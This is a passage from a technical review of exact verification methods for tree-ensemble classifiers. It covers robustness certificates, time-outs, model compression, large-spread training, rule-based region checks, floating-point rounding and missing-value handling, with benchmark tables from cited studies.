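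The range of 0.1 to 1,000 seconds may also leave out some difficult cases. Two of the eight methods are missing from the results on the three larger datasets, mostly because they could not finish within 48 hours.

Integer programming and logic solvers have since handled larger ensembles on some questions. Kumar mentions a framework that combines the two and handles ensembles of 800 trees, but it looks for sensitivity to particular features, so that figure doesn't directly apply to other questions.

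### Asking the same question many times

Users often ask the same question about thousands of inputs to one model. For this case, Cascioli and colleagues first run the reduced search described earlier, with most features fixed, and run the full search only if the reduced one finds nothing.

They tested the method with and without this fallback on ten two-class datasets with between 33 and 784 features, using ensembles of 50 trees. For each model, they checked 10,000 inputs with Veritas and with the integer program. The full search could take up to a minute per input, while the reduced search had a limit of one second for the integer program and 0.1 seconds for Veritas. Here are some of the results:

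| Dataset | Verifier | Ensemble | Time, full search | Speed-up, reduced search only | Speed-up, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | Integer program | Boosted | 9.9 min | 3.3× | 2.1× |
| mnist | Integer program | Boosted | 23.9 min | 6.9× | 5.1× |
| higgs | Integer program | Forest | 5.1 h | 3.0× | 1.4× |
| mnist | Veritas | Boosted | 48 s | 2.5× | 2.1× |
| higgs | Veritas | Forest | 41.8 min | 21.4× | 2.5× |
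| roadsafety | Veritas | Forest | 40.6 min | 33.5× | 3.1× |
| vehicle | Veritas | Forest | 42.8 min | 9.1× | 1.1× |

Across all the experiments, including those on a type of forest trained to be robust, the reduced search was 9 times faster on average, and the version with fallback was 4 times faster. The method let only 17% of the features vary on average, and it needed the full search for 10.5% of the inputs. On some forests, those full searches used up most of the time saved.

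The reduced search can miss counterexamples. Cascioli and colleagues count a false negative when the reduced search proves that its smaller region contains no counterexamples but the full search finds one elsewhere. This happened for 7.5% of the inputs on average and for 17.1% in the worst experiment. The statistical test that selects the features is meant to keep the false negative rate below 25%, with 90% confidence.

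In the toy forest, suppose each feature of the person with Age 32, Height 175 and BMI 20 can change by up to 30. If we fix the height at 175, four leaf combinations remain and class 2 wins all of them, so the reduced search would correctly find no counterexample. But the full region also allows a height of 201, which gives [16, 20, 8] and therefore class 1, so the proof is valid only for people whose height is exactly 175.

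The reduced search succeeds with a better choice of features. If we fix age and BMI and vary only height, two combinations remain, and one of them is the counterexample, so we don't need the full search.

Certifying the full region always requires the full search. For a robust input, the reduced search just adds time, so the method saves time only on inputs that have a counterexample.

Almost all the inputs in these experiments seem to have had a counterexample. In their preprint, Cascioli and colleagues report that for boosted trees on MNIST, the integer program needed the full search for 2.1% of the inputs. The false-negative rate was also 2.1%, so apart from rounding, all of those full searches found a counterexample. The regions were very large. On covtype, for example, the radius for boosted trees was 0.1, while the average distance to a misclassified input in the 2021 comparison was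 about 0.008. (The two covtype models were different, but probably not different enough to explain this gap.) The measured speed-ups are therefore good evidence about finding counterexamples but weak evidence about producing certificates. On a robust model, the version that falls back to the full search might save no time.

Fixing features can also make measured distances too large. If the integer program searches a reduced region for the closest counterexample, it can miss a closer one that requires changing a fixed feature. The distance it finds is therefore an upper bound on the true distance, unlike the lower bounds from Veritas.

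### What a time-out means for reported robustness

When a check of a single region times out, the user has no certificate, however long the verifier has run without finding a counterexample. A robustness figure for a whole test set can still be useful if it accounts for the undecided inputs. If a verifier certifies 9,000 of 10,000 inputs, refutes 700 and leaves 300 undecided, the true share of robust inputs is between 90% and 93%.

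Counting the time-outs as not robust gives 90%, a valid lower bound. Counting them as robust gives 93%, which is unproven. Leaving them out gives 9,000 out of 9,700, or 92.8%, but the undecided inputs are probably not robust at the same rate as the others, because a verifier is more likely to time out when the margin is close to zero.

A limit on total running time reduces the number of inputs tested but doesn't necessarily bias the sample. In the preprint, Cascioli and colleagues gave each experiment six hours. For a forest on a dataset called prostate, the integer program reached only 5.7% of the 10,000 inputs, although they had limited the forest to 25 trees. If the inputs were in random order, those roughly 570 would be a fair sample, and the share of robust inputs estimated from them would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. A limit on each question specifically removes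 the hard questions, so increasing the number of inputs doesn't correct the bias.

Time-outs can also make an approximate method look more accurate than it is. Naik and colleagues could compare their approximate counts of sensitive cells with exact counts only on problems that an exact counter had finished. The error was negligible on most of these, but it may be greater on larger problems, where people most need an approximation.

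A useful report gives the time limit and the numbers of certified, refuted and undecided inputs. These figures are also needed to interpret average running times, because a query stopped at a one-minute limit adds only one minute to the average, even if it would have taken a day to finish.

### Making the model smaller first

Verification time can grow exponentially with the size of an ensemble, so removing half the trees can cut the time by much more than half. A certificate for the smaller model may or may not apply to the original, depending on the compression method.

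*Compressing tree ensembles through Level-wise Optimization and Pruning* (Devos, Martens and colleagues, 2025) gives easier verification as one reason for compressing models. Its method, LOP, removes whole trees or parts of trees and adjusts the values in the remaining leaves, aiming to lose less than half a percentage point of performance on validation data. LOP often compresses models 10 to 100 times more than competing methods. But two models with almost the same accuracy can give different predictions for many inputs, so a certificate for the compressed model does not cover the original. The user has to deploy the compressed model for the certificate to apply.

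*Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prune a boosted ensemble without changing its prediction for any possible input. The algorithm first prunes the ensemble so that it agrees with the original on a finite set of points. It then searches for inputs on which the two disagree, adds them to the set and prunes again, until it finds none. A certificate for the pruned model also holds for the original, because both assign the same class everywhere. The search for disagreements can also be hard, but it is needed only once per model, and every later check benefits from the smaller ensemble.

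*PACE* (2026) describes earlier work on replacing the ensemble with a single tree. An exact replacement may still be very large, like the combined tree discussed above. Other methods train a much smaller tree on the ensemble's predictions for artificial inputs, but they don't guarantee that the tree's predictions match the ensemble's.

*PINE* (2026) prunes boosted trees while preserving predictions only for realistic inputs, so it can remove more trees than methods that preserve the prediction for every input. It uses calibration data to define the region of realistic inputs, and its statistical guarantee requires new data to come from the same source. A certificate for the pruned model applies to the original only where the two models are known to agree, and a box around an unusual patient may extend well outside that region. PINE uses integer programs to prove this agreement. If a solver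 reaches its time limit before completing the proof, the pruned model may give different predictions even for realistic inputs.

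## Training ensembles that can be certified in polynomial time

Even a compressed model can take too long to check exactly. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* proposes restricting the model during training instead, so that every later check is easy. Exact checking is NP-hard for tree ensembles in general, but a restricted family may allow polynomial-time checks, as stumps do for box regions.

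### Keeping thresholds apart

The sum of each tree's best leaf overestimates the true maximum when no single input can reach all of those leaves. Inside a box, two leaves from different trees can be incompatible in this way only if both trees test the same feature at thresholds within the box. An ensemble is large-spread for a radius k if, on every feature, the thresholds of different trees are more than 2k apart. Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart.

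In a max-norm ball of radius k, each feature varies over an interval of width 2k. If different trees' thresholds on the same feature are more than 2k apart, at most one tree has thresholds inside that interval. Every other tree's tests on the feature give the same result across the interval, so changing that feature within the ball can affect at most one tree.

When the features are divided among the trees so that no two trees share one, we can move a tree to any leaf it can reach in the region without moving the other trees. Some input in the region therefore reaches every combination of one reachable leaf per tree, so the ensemble's exact maximum score is the sum of each tree's largest reachable leaf value.

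Trees 1 and 2 of the toy forest, for example, can be treated as a two-class ensemble that adds up class 0's counts minus class 1's. Tree 1 returns 3 below age 40 and −13 from 40 on. Tree 2 returns −1 for heights below 200; otherwise, it returns −14 below age 50 and 5 from 50 on. Age is the only feature that both trees test, and its thresholds, 40 and 50, are 10 apart, so the pair is large-spread for any k below 5.

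With k = 4, consider someone aged 42 with Height 202, who scores −13 − 14 = −27 and gets class 1. Ages from 38 to 46 include only tree 1's threshold, and tree 1's output can rise to 3. Tree 2's output can rise to −1 for Heights from 198 to 206, so the total can reach 2. Someone aged 39 with Height 199 gets this score and is therefore a counterexample.

The condition fails with k = 6. For someone aged 45 with Height 220, the ages from 39 to 51 include both thresholds. The best leaves are 3 and 5, the same impossible pair that made the per-tree bound too high earlier. They add up to 8, but the real totals are −11, −27 and −8, so class 0 never wins.

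The complete toy forest isn't large-spread for any k, because trees 2 and 3 both test height at exactly 200.

### Forests in which each tree has one vote

The 2023 method applies to forests with two classes and an odd number of trees, m, each with one vote. For each tree, the algorithm finds the smallest change to the input that makes the tree vote for the wrong class. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees can switch within the radius k, the prediction is safe. Otherwise, the algorithm takes the (m + 1)/2 trees that need the smallest changes and computes the size of those changes combined.

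Because these changes affect different features, the size of the combined change can be calculated directly from their individual sizes. Suppose a forest has five trees, k is 0.01, and the three smallest changes, each to a single feature, are 0.002, 0.004 and 0.005. Under the max norm, the combined size is the largest of them, 0.005, so there is a counterexample. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the changes to all features, it is 0.011, so the prediction is safe. Under the L2 norm, which is the straight-line distance, it is about 0.0067, so there is again a counterexample.

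The check is exact for all these norms and for the L0 norm, which counts the changed features. It takes time proportional to N + m log m, where N is the total number of nodes and the m log m term comes from sorting the trees by cost.

### Boosted trees

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to two-class boosted ensembles, and a longer version appeared in 2025. For the max norm, the exact check is the per-tree bound described earlier, which takes time linear in the number of nodes.

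Under other norms, the changes for all the trees count toward one shared limit, and boosted trees differ in how much they can add to the score. Suppose the L1 limit is 10 and a counterexample must raise the score by 8. One tree can add 5 with a perturbation of 6, and two others can add 4 each with a perturbation of 5 each, so those two together are enough. An algorithm that starts with the largest gain, or the largest gain per unit of perturbation, picks the first tree and then has only 4 left, which is too little for either of the others.

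This is a form of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Calzavara and colleagues prove that the L1 check is NP-hard by translating the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a given total. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, they build three stumps on separate features. Each stump returns its number if its feature exceeds that number, and 0 otherwise. All features start at 0.25, so switching on the stumps takes changes of slightly more than 2.75, 4.75 and 5.75. If the given total is 8, the features can change by at most 8 altogether, and a counterexample must score at least 8. Switching on the 3 and the 5 takes a change of about 7.5 and scores 8, so there is a counterexample. If the total is 10, the 3 and the 6 score only 9, and the 5 and the 6 need a change of about 10.5, so the prediction is safe.

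Their algorithm fills a table with one row per tree and one column per unit of budget. Each entry holds the highest gain that the trees so far can achieve within that budget. The algorithm computes each row from the previous one by trying every leaf of that row's tree. This is quick if the budget is a small whole number. For L1 and L2, the algorithm first multiplies the distances by a power of ten, and each extra decimal place can make the table ten times wider or more. Rounding the distances down and the budget up keeps the table small and the check sound, but can raise false alarms.

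The theorem also states that the problem is NP-hard for L0, which must be a mistake unless P = NP, because the algorithm runs in polynomial time for L0. No change can affect more features than the model has, so the table needs at most one column per feature, plus one for zero. The proof's reduction creates as many features as the value of each number, so a 20-digit number would need more than 10^19 features, and the reduction does not run in polynomial time. Exact checking of large-spread boosted trees therefore takes polynomial time for the max norm and L0 but is NP-hard for L1.

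### More classes and wider regions

Both methods cover only two classes, and the MNIST experiments only distinguish 2s from 6s. Calzavara and colleagues suggest handling more classes by training one ensemble per class against the rest, but they don't test this.

When we apply the spread condition to the class margin, untargeted questions are easy in max-norm balls, because pairwise comparisons decide them exactly and each comparison takes linear time. Targeted questions are also easy for boosted trees if the trees of all classes together are large-spread. Each boosted tree contributes to only one class, so under this condition a single input in the region can give the target its highest possible score and every rival its lowest. Veritas's starting bound on the margin is therefore exact.

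For forests whose leaves hold scores for all classes, targeted questions remain NP-hard even with three classes. Suppose each tree has two leaves, one adding a whole number to the first rival's score and the other adding the same number to the second rival's. If the target has a fixed score half a point above half the total of these numbers, it can win only if the numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a division exists is another standard NP-complete problem. Each tree can use its own feature, so keeping thresholds apart doesn't make the problem easier.

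The argument depends only on the width of the intervals, so it holds for every box that is at most 2k wide in each feature, wherever the box lies, but not for wider ones. We could prove that a model never predicts a class anywhere by cutting the input space into boxes of this size. With ten features that run from 0 to 1 and k = 0.015, this would take about 2 × 10^15 boxes.

A wider region can still satisfy the condition. In the toy forest, the box of radius 20 around the person aged 32 leaves only an age test in tree 1 and a BMI test in tree 3 undecided. Adding up the best leaf from each tree therefore gives the exact maximum for any pair of classes in that box, even though the forest isn't large-spread.

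### Enforcing the condition during training

The 2023 researchers' method trains a large forest, keeps only trees that don't conflict, and also moves thresholds. It moves thresholds because choosing a given number of non-conflicting trees is NP-hard, and because in the ordinary forests the researchers trained, every pair of trees broke the condition.

The training algorithm trains two to six times as many trees as needed, starts from a random one, and repeatedly adds the tree with the fewest conflicting features. When two thresholds are too close, it lowers one and raises the other by the same random amount, between 0.5k and 1.5k. It repeats this for up to 100 or 500 rounds and discards the new tree if conflicts remain. With k = 4, it could move the height thresholds of trees 2 and 3 in the toy forest to 195 and 205, which would make the whole forest large-spread. Moving the thresholds changes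 the model, so someone aged 35 with height 200 and BMI 30 would get [9, 21, 20] instead of [9, 36, 9].

Training can fail if there are too many conflicts. To make this less likely, the method can divide the features into groups and train part of the forest on each, because trees that share no features never conflict. Training took under three minutes in most settings, but about half an hour for 101 trees of depth six on Webspam, a spam dataset, at the largest radius.

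For boosted trees, Calzavara and colleagues modified the boosting library LightGBM so that once a tree has used a threshold, later trees can't use any threshold on the same feature within 2k of it. Unlike the forest method, this never moves a threshold after training has chosen it, and later trees can correct errors that the restriction causes. But training stops early if the available thresholds run out.

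The restriction is severe when there are few features. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can test it when k = 0.015, and only five can when k = 0.1. In a model with four features and 100 trees, k = 0.1 would therefore allow at most 20 trees to contain any tests, leaving at least 80 with none.

### What the restriction costs in accuracy

The following results are for ensembles of 101 trees and the largest max-norm changes tested in the 2023 study. The forests have a maximum depth of six. The boosted trees, which Calzavara and colleagues added in the published version of their paper, have up to 64 leaves. Robustness is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly throughout the region. REWEMA is a malware dataset.

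| Dataset | Radius k | Accuracy, ordinary forest | Accuracy, large-spread forest | Accuracy, large-spread boosted | Robustness, ordinary forest | Robustness, large-spread forest | Robustness, large-spread boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | not tested | 0.78 | 0.88 | not tested |
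| Webspam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The restriction can make forests less accurate. The 2023 paper calls the loss acceptable, but on REWEMA the error rate rises from 2% to 12%. Even at the smallest radius on that dataset, accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.89, while robustness rises only from 0.88 to 0.89. Adding trees can also lower accuracy. On Webspam at the largest radius, a large-spread forest of 25 trees with depth four reached an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the larger forest.

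Boosting largely removes this problem on the datasets tested. Calzavara and colleagues also compared large-spread boosted trees with ordinary ones, tuning both for accuracy and allowing up to 500 trees. In all nine max-norm settings, on three datasets, the two had the same accuracy to two decimal places. Under L0 and L1, the largest drop in accuracy was from 0.99 to 0.96 on Webspam, which is roughly four times as many errors. For L0, the condition prevents any two trees from sharing a feature, because L0 doesn't limit how much a feature can change.

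Large-spread models are often more robust than ordinary ones, but on Fashion-MNIST with an L1 budget of 0.15, robustness fell from 0.72 to 0.66. Calzavara and colleagues attribute such drops to the large-spread model being smaller. Where robustness improves, it may be partly because training shifts to other features. On REWEMA, the large-spread forests relied more on categorical and ordinal features, whose values are usually too far apart for a small change to cross a threshold.

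These datasets have between 254 and 784 features, which makes it easier to keep thresholds apart. The published paper on boosted trees also includes two Twitter spam datasets with 15 and 25 features. On these two, Calzavara and colleagues checked three limits on how much the score may change, for example when an attacker alters only features that are cheap to manipulate. Accuracy was at most two percentage points below that of ordinary boosted trees. Every test input met all three limits. Each check took at most 12 seconds for a whole test set, and the larger test set has 63,401 inputs. These results are encouraging for models with few features, but they don't show how accuracy would change at larger radii.

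### Verification time and memory

CARVE, the verifier for large-spread forests, checked the MNIST test set of about 4,200 images for a 101-tree model in 129 seconds. It used 0.03 GB of memory and decided every image. For an ordinary forest of the same size, Silva, with a limit of one minute per image, took 14,448 seconds, used up to 64 GB, and left 190 images undecided.

The verifier for boosted trees, CARVE-GBM, was also usually much faster than exact tools on ordinary models with the same numbers of trees and nodes. These are the times for 500 test inputs at the largest radius for each norm, using Silva for the max norm and the integer program for the others:

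| Dataset | Max norm, Silva | Max norm, CARVE-GBM | L0, integer program | L0, CARVE-GBM | L1, integer program | L1, CARVE-GBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 3,448 s | 4 s | 23 s | 1 s | 39 s | 4 s |
| MNIST | 3 s | 3 s | 23 s | 1 s | 46 s | 4 s |
| Webspam | 2,142 s | 4 s | 902 s | 2 s | 424 s | 5 s |

On MNIST, Silva was as fast as CARVE-GBM, and it was faster at the smallest radius, where it took one second and CARVE-GBM took 13. In a separate test on Fashion-MNIST, CARVE-GBM's speed advantage grew with the number of trees and exceeded a factor of 400 at 125 trees.

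These comparisons change both the model and the verifier, so running Silva on the large-spread models too would be useful. Silva, Veritas and the later version of VoTE all begin by bounding each tree's output separately and adding the bounds. For two-class large-spread models, the result is exact in a small enough box, so these verifiers should certify robust inputs without splitting the region. The speed-up therefore probably comes more from the training than from the new verifiers.

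In July 2025, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* still stated that nobody had designed a training method for low verification time. This refers to forests trained to resist attacks, whereas large-spread training aims at fast verification and improves robustness only as a side effect. Calzavara and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of training but do not test this.

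## Specifying a region and knowing what the certificate covers

Large-spread training makes checks fast only in narrow boxes, such as those containing only slightly changed versions of one input. Many requirements concern much wider regions and don't refer to any particular input. They usually have the form "if the features are in these ranges, the model must never predict this class".

### From a rule to a region

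To check such a rule, we restrict each feature it mentions to the stated interval and let every other feature take any permitted value. For example, suppose the rule is that the toy forest never assigns class 1 to anyone aged 50 or over who is shorter than 200. The region is then age ≥ 50, height < 200 and any BMI. Only two leaf combinations intersect it, with totals [15, 22, 26] and [8, 23, 38]. In both, class 1's total is at least 4 below class 2's, so the rule holds. If a rule contains "or", as in "under 18 or over 90", we check each alternative as a separate region.

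A certificate applies only to inputs within the permitted ranges. For his study of lateral spreading, Kumar set these ranges by rounding the limits of the observed data. As a result, his certificates don't cover two of the 7,291 observed sites, one with a slope of 10.9% and the other with shaking of 0.329 g.

### Four rules for lateral spreading

Kumar checked these rules:

- Groundwater: if the water table is more than 5 m down, the model must not predict spreading.
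- Shaking: stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- Distance: more than 2.5 km from a free face, with shaking below 0.35 g, the model must not predict spreading.
- Flat ground: the same as the distance rule, but only for slopes below 0.1%.

The shaking rule compares two inputs, so a single region cannot represent it. The flat-ground region lies inside the distance region, so any model that satisfies the distance rule also satisfies the flat-ground rule.

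The boosted model of 100 trees broke all four rules, and the logic solver Z3 found each counterexample within a second. For the groundwater rule, Z3 returned a narrow violation, a site with water at 5.001 m and a predicted probability of 52%. Kumar also shows a more serious one, with water at 5.65 m and a predicted probability of 91%. A logic solver stops at the first counterexample, which may be far from the worst one. To learn how serious a violation is, we have to maximise the score over the region.

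The distance rule failed between 2.500 and 2.505 km, a range the grid search missed. Violations at the edge of a region are unsurprising, because the trees' thresholds come from the training data, not the rule. Here, a leaf combination for sites slightly closer than 2.5 km probably extends a few metres too far. If this is the only violation, the model would pass with the limit at 2.51 km, and a second check could prove it.

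The groundwater rule has no such easy fix, since it failed at all seven limits that Kumar tried between 3 and 6 m. (The failure at 6 m implies the other six, because a site with water deeper than 6 m is in all seven regions.)

### Retraining after a rule fails

After these failures, Kumar retrained the model under constraints and checked it again. XGBoost can force a model's score to move in only one direction as a feature increases. He required the score to fall with groundwater depth and distance and to rise with shaking. He also trained explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up functions of one or two features each. These functions are piecewise constant too, so the solver can check them the same way.

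| Model | Test accuracy | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | 82.5% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| Boosted trees, three features constrained | 69.3% | broken | proved | broken | broken |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| EBM, shaking constrained | 70.5% | broken | proved | broken | broken |
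| EBM, all four features constrained | 67.2% | broken | proved | proved | proved |

The constraints control the direction of an effect but not the level of the score. The score can fall at every step as the water gets deeper and still be above zero at 5 m, if the other features raise it enough. The constraints also greatly reduced accuracy. Among 33 model variants, none with an accuracy above 80% satisfied even the shaking rule.

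Kumar calls the last remaining violation thin because its counterexample has a probability of only 50.3%, but this may understate the problem. The counterexample has a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g, and in this model a steeper slope or stronger shaking never lowers the score. A site with the same water level and distance but the steepest slope and strongest shaking in the permitted range would therefore score at least as high.

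If a two-class model is monotone in every feature, its highest score in a box is at a known corner, so a single prediction at that corner can replace the search.

Each single-ensemble check of the boosted trees took less than a second, but checking the distance rule on the unconstrained EBM, whose formula is much larger, took 1,331 seconds. These models have only four features, so the times are a poor guide to larger problems. For tree ensembles that act as policies, Jain and colleagues found that Veritas outperformed Z3 and Gurobi on all but the smallest problems.

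### Inputs that cannot exist

A box may contain inputs that never occur. Suppose a model stores a person's smoking status as three indicators, "never", "former" and "current", exactly one of which is 1. One tree returns 2 if "never" is 1 and −1 otherwise, a second tree does the same for "current", and the base score is −2. People who have never smoked and current smokers score −1, and former smokers score −4, so the model never predicts the positive class. But a verifier that treats the indicators as independent will find a score of 2, with "never" and "current" both set to 1.

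Ignoring the link between the indicators makes the region larger than necessary. A certificate for the larger region still holds for every realistic input inside it, but a counterexample may describe a person who cannot exist.

Adding a constraint that is too strict is more dangerous. Some software sets all the indicators to 0 for a category that was absent from the training data. If the verifier requires exactly one indicator to be 1, its certificate doesn't cover inputs with such a category.

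With one categorical feature, any verifier for boxes can handle the constraint exactly by checking one box per category. This becomes impractical with several such features, because five features with ten categories each require 100,000 boxes. A verifier could also ignore the constraint during the search and discard impossible solutions afterwards, but Devos and colleagues consider this inefficient because constraints often rule out large parts of the search space. Veritas can instead apply the constraint during the search, as with the word limit for YouTube videos. Devos and colleagues did this for a soccer model that estimates the chance of a goal within the next ten actions, so that every action the search proposed had exactly one type, such as a pass or a shot. An integer program or a logical formula can express the same constraint as one extra condition.

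Whole numbers are easier to handle. Suppose one tree tests "age ≤ 41" and another tests "age ≤ 41.5". A verifier for boxes will consider ages between 41 and 41.5, although no whole number lies there. The two tests are equivalent for whole numbers, so we can remove this impossible box by rounding the thresholds of all "at most" tests down before verification. For strict tests we round up instead, so "age < 41.5" becomes "age < 42". If we also round the limits of the region, every remaining box contains at least one whole-number age.

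Other features are related by a formula. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so a person 2 m tall with a BMI of 28 weighs 112 kg. If the toy forest had a fourth tree that tested weight, a verifier might combine a leaf for tall people with a BMI of 28 or more and a leaf for weights below 80 kg. To exclude such impossible combinations, a search can calculate which BMIs are possible for the weights and heights in the box, and reject the box if none of them is in its BMI interval. A linear program cannot include the BMI formula directly, but it can include linear constraints such as "years in work cannot exceed age".

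### Thresholds and rounding in the running program

A verifier analyses a mathematical description of the model, which may differ slightly from the deployed program, for example in how it handles a feature value equal to a threshold. XGBoost and Veritas use strict tests such as "Height < 200", while scikit-learn and the definition in Chandra and colleagues use "≤".

In the toy forest, this changes the answer for the person aged 32 with Height 175 and BMI 20 at a radius of 25, where the region includes heights up to exactly 200. With "Height < 200", someone of height 200 can get class 1, so there is a counterexample. With "Height ≤ 200", class 2 wins throughout the region. A converter can translate between the two forms exactly, because "x ≤ τ" is the same as "x < the next larger number that the computer can store". (In their paper on sensitivity, Naik and colleagues define the tests with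 "≤" but encode them with "<". This hardly matters for counting regions, but it would matter for an input exactly on a threshold.)

The program may also round its inputs. XGBoost uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which cannot represent every whole number above 16,777,216. An account balance of 16,777,219 cents becomes 16,777,220, so it fails the test "balance < 16,777,220" when it should pass. Rounding can make two numbers equal but never reverses their order. So if we round the region's limits the same way the program rounds inputs, the new region contains every input from the original region after rounding, and a certificate for the new region covers the whole original region.

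Computers also round each time they add a leaf value, so the order of the additions can affect the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on neural networks, gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which can come out as 0 instead of 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

Suppose an input to a tree ensemble reaches leaves with the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.70000001. Their exact sum is −0.00000001, so in exact arithmetic the model doesn't predict the positive class. A program that stores the values as 32-bit floating-point numbers and adds them in this order gets a positive sum, about 0.00000006. If it adds 0.4 before 0.2, it gets exactly 0.

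To repair the certificate, we need a bound on the rounding error. If a program rounds m leaf values to 32 bits and adds them in any order, the total error is at most about

m × 0.00000006 × S,

where S is the sum of the values with their minus signs removed. In the example, m is 4 and S is 1.4, so the error is at most about 0.0000003. A maximum score of −0.000001 would therefore be safe, but −0.00000001 is too close to zero. For 1,000 trees with leaf values between −0.1 and 0.1, the bound is about 0.006. When we compare two class scores, each has its own rounding error, so the safety margin must cover the sum of both bounds.

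Adding a safety margin for rounding takes almost no extra work. We check whether the target's margin can be above −0.006 rather than above 0. If it can't, rounding cannot produce a counterexample. Models whose leaves hold votes or other whole numbers don't need this, because 32-bit floating-point arithmetic adds whole numbers exactly as long as the totals stay below about 16.8 million.

Rounding can also create ties after the addition. A 32-bit program that converts the score of 0.00000006 into a probability gets exactly 0.5. It then returns the positive class if it tests for "at least 0.5", but not if it tests for "more than 0.5". The safety margin should be large enough to cover this conversion too.

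This is a known problem for neural networks. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows how to find inputs that expose false certificates from two verifiers. Tree ensembles are easier to protect because they only compare and add numbers before the final conversion to probabilities.

Kumar converted the thresholds, leaf values and inputs of his XGBoost models to 32-bit numbers and confirmed every counterexample on the real model. A certificate can't be confirmed this way because there is no single input to run. For the EBMs, which include the only model that passed a region check, he compared the encoding with the program on 20 test inputs, and the scores agreed to within 10^−12. This is good evidence that the encoding is right, but checking the rules again with a small safety margin would strengthen the claim.

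### Missing values and conversion

A missing value is not in any interval, so a certificate for a box doesn't cover inputs with missing features. XGBoost learns a default branch separately for each test and sends missing values down it, so an input with missing features can reach a combination of leaves that no complete input can.

For example, the toy forest never predicts class 0 when age, height and BMI are all present, but it can when age is missing. Suppose the default branch for age is the left one in tree 1 (under 40) and the right one in tree 2 (50 or over). Someone with a missing age, height 205 and BMI 20 then gets [5, 2, 4] + [5, 0, 0] + [8, 1, 1] = [18, 3, 5], so the forest predicts class 0. To cover such inputs, we can replace every test on the missing feature with its default branch and check the simplified forest separately. If several features can be missing, each combination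 of missing features needs its own check, unless the verifier treats "missing" as an extra value of the feature.

Conversion tools handle these details differently. *Treelite's Specifying models using model builder* requires users to state the comparison operator and default direction of every test. CAISAR, an open-source verification platform, marks every missing-value branch as "left" when it imports an XGBoost model, according to the source code in OCaml's *package caisar*. The type definition for version 5.0 allows no other direction. In the example above, the person with a missing age would then get [16, 20, 8] and class 1, and the verifier would miss the counterexample.

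Another common error is leaving out the base score, which XGBoost stores separately from the exported trees. Kumar warns that this shifts every score by a constant. If the trees alone have a maximum score of −0.1 in a region and the base score is 0.2, the true maximum is 0.1, and a certificate based on the trees alone is false.

Comparing predictions before and after conversion catches many mistakes. In one example from the UXL Foundation, a scikit-learn model goes through two conversions, and its predictions on 100 random inputs must match to within about one part in a million. But random inputs seldom land exactly on a threshold, and the ones in this example have no missing values, so the test set should also include inputs exactly on the thresholds and inputs with missing values.

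If a model is unchanged after conversion to another format and back, the conversion has lost no information, but the two programs may still interpret the model differently. Running two independent verifiers on the same questions can reveal further errors. Linköpings universitet's *Formal Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports that Silva and VoTE gave different robustness figures, which led to the discovery of bugs in both tools.

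### Properties that compare several inputs

A certificate for one region and one class cannot express how predictions at different inputs relate to each other. For the shaking rule, a direct check has to compare two sites that differ only in shaking, and it took Kumar 480 seconds on the constrained boosted model. He also checked the trees one at a time, which took 0.6 seconds for all 100. If no tree's output falls as shaking increases, their sum cannot fall either. (If one tree fails this test, the ensemble may still pass, because other trees can compensate.)

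Sensitivity to features such as age or gender, which Naik and colleagues count over the whole input space, also involves two inputs. A glitch involves three. Chandra and colleagues describe an admissions model that rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They also found a glitch in a breast-cancer model, and three oncologists independently confirmed that it was an anomaly. Veritas's search over pairs of inputs can handle some two-input questions, but not glitches.

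### A certified model can still be wrong

A certificate proves that the model never predicts a class in a region, but that class may sometimes be the right answer there. Kumar also distinguishes the model from the ground it describes. Only four training sites fall in the region of his distance rule, and none of them spread. If a future site 2.6 km from a free face did spread under weak shaking, a model certified for this rule would miss it.

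Obeying the rules is also weak evidence that a model is useful. A model that always predicts "no spreading" obeys all four rules and is correct for 58% of the sites in the dataset.

When a model breaks a rule, the fault may be in the data. Devos and colleagues used Veritas to find the most promising places to shoot from outside the penalty box in soccer, and some were near the corner spots. The data contained 11 shots from there, eight of them goals. They suggest that the people who labelled the matches probably recorded a kick from the corner as a shot only if it led to a goal or a save, and otherwise as a pass or a cross. Correcting the labels would fix this problem, whereas forcing the model to predict a low chance of a goal near the corners would hide it.
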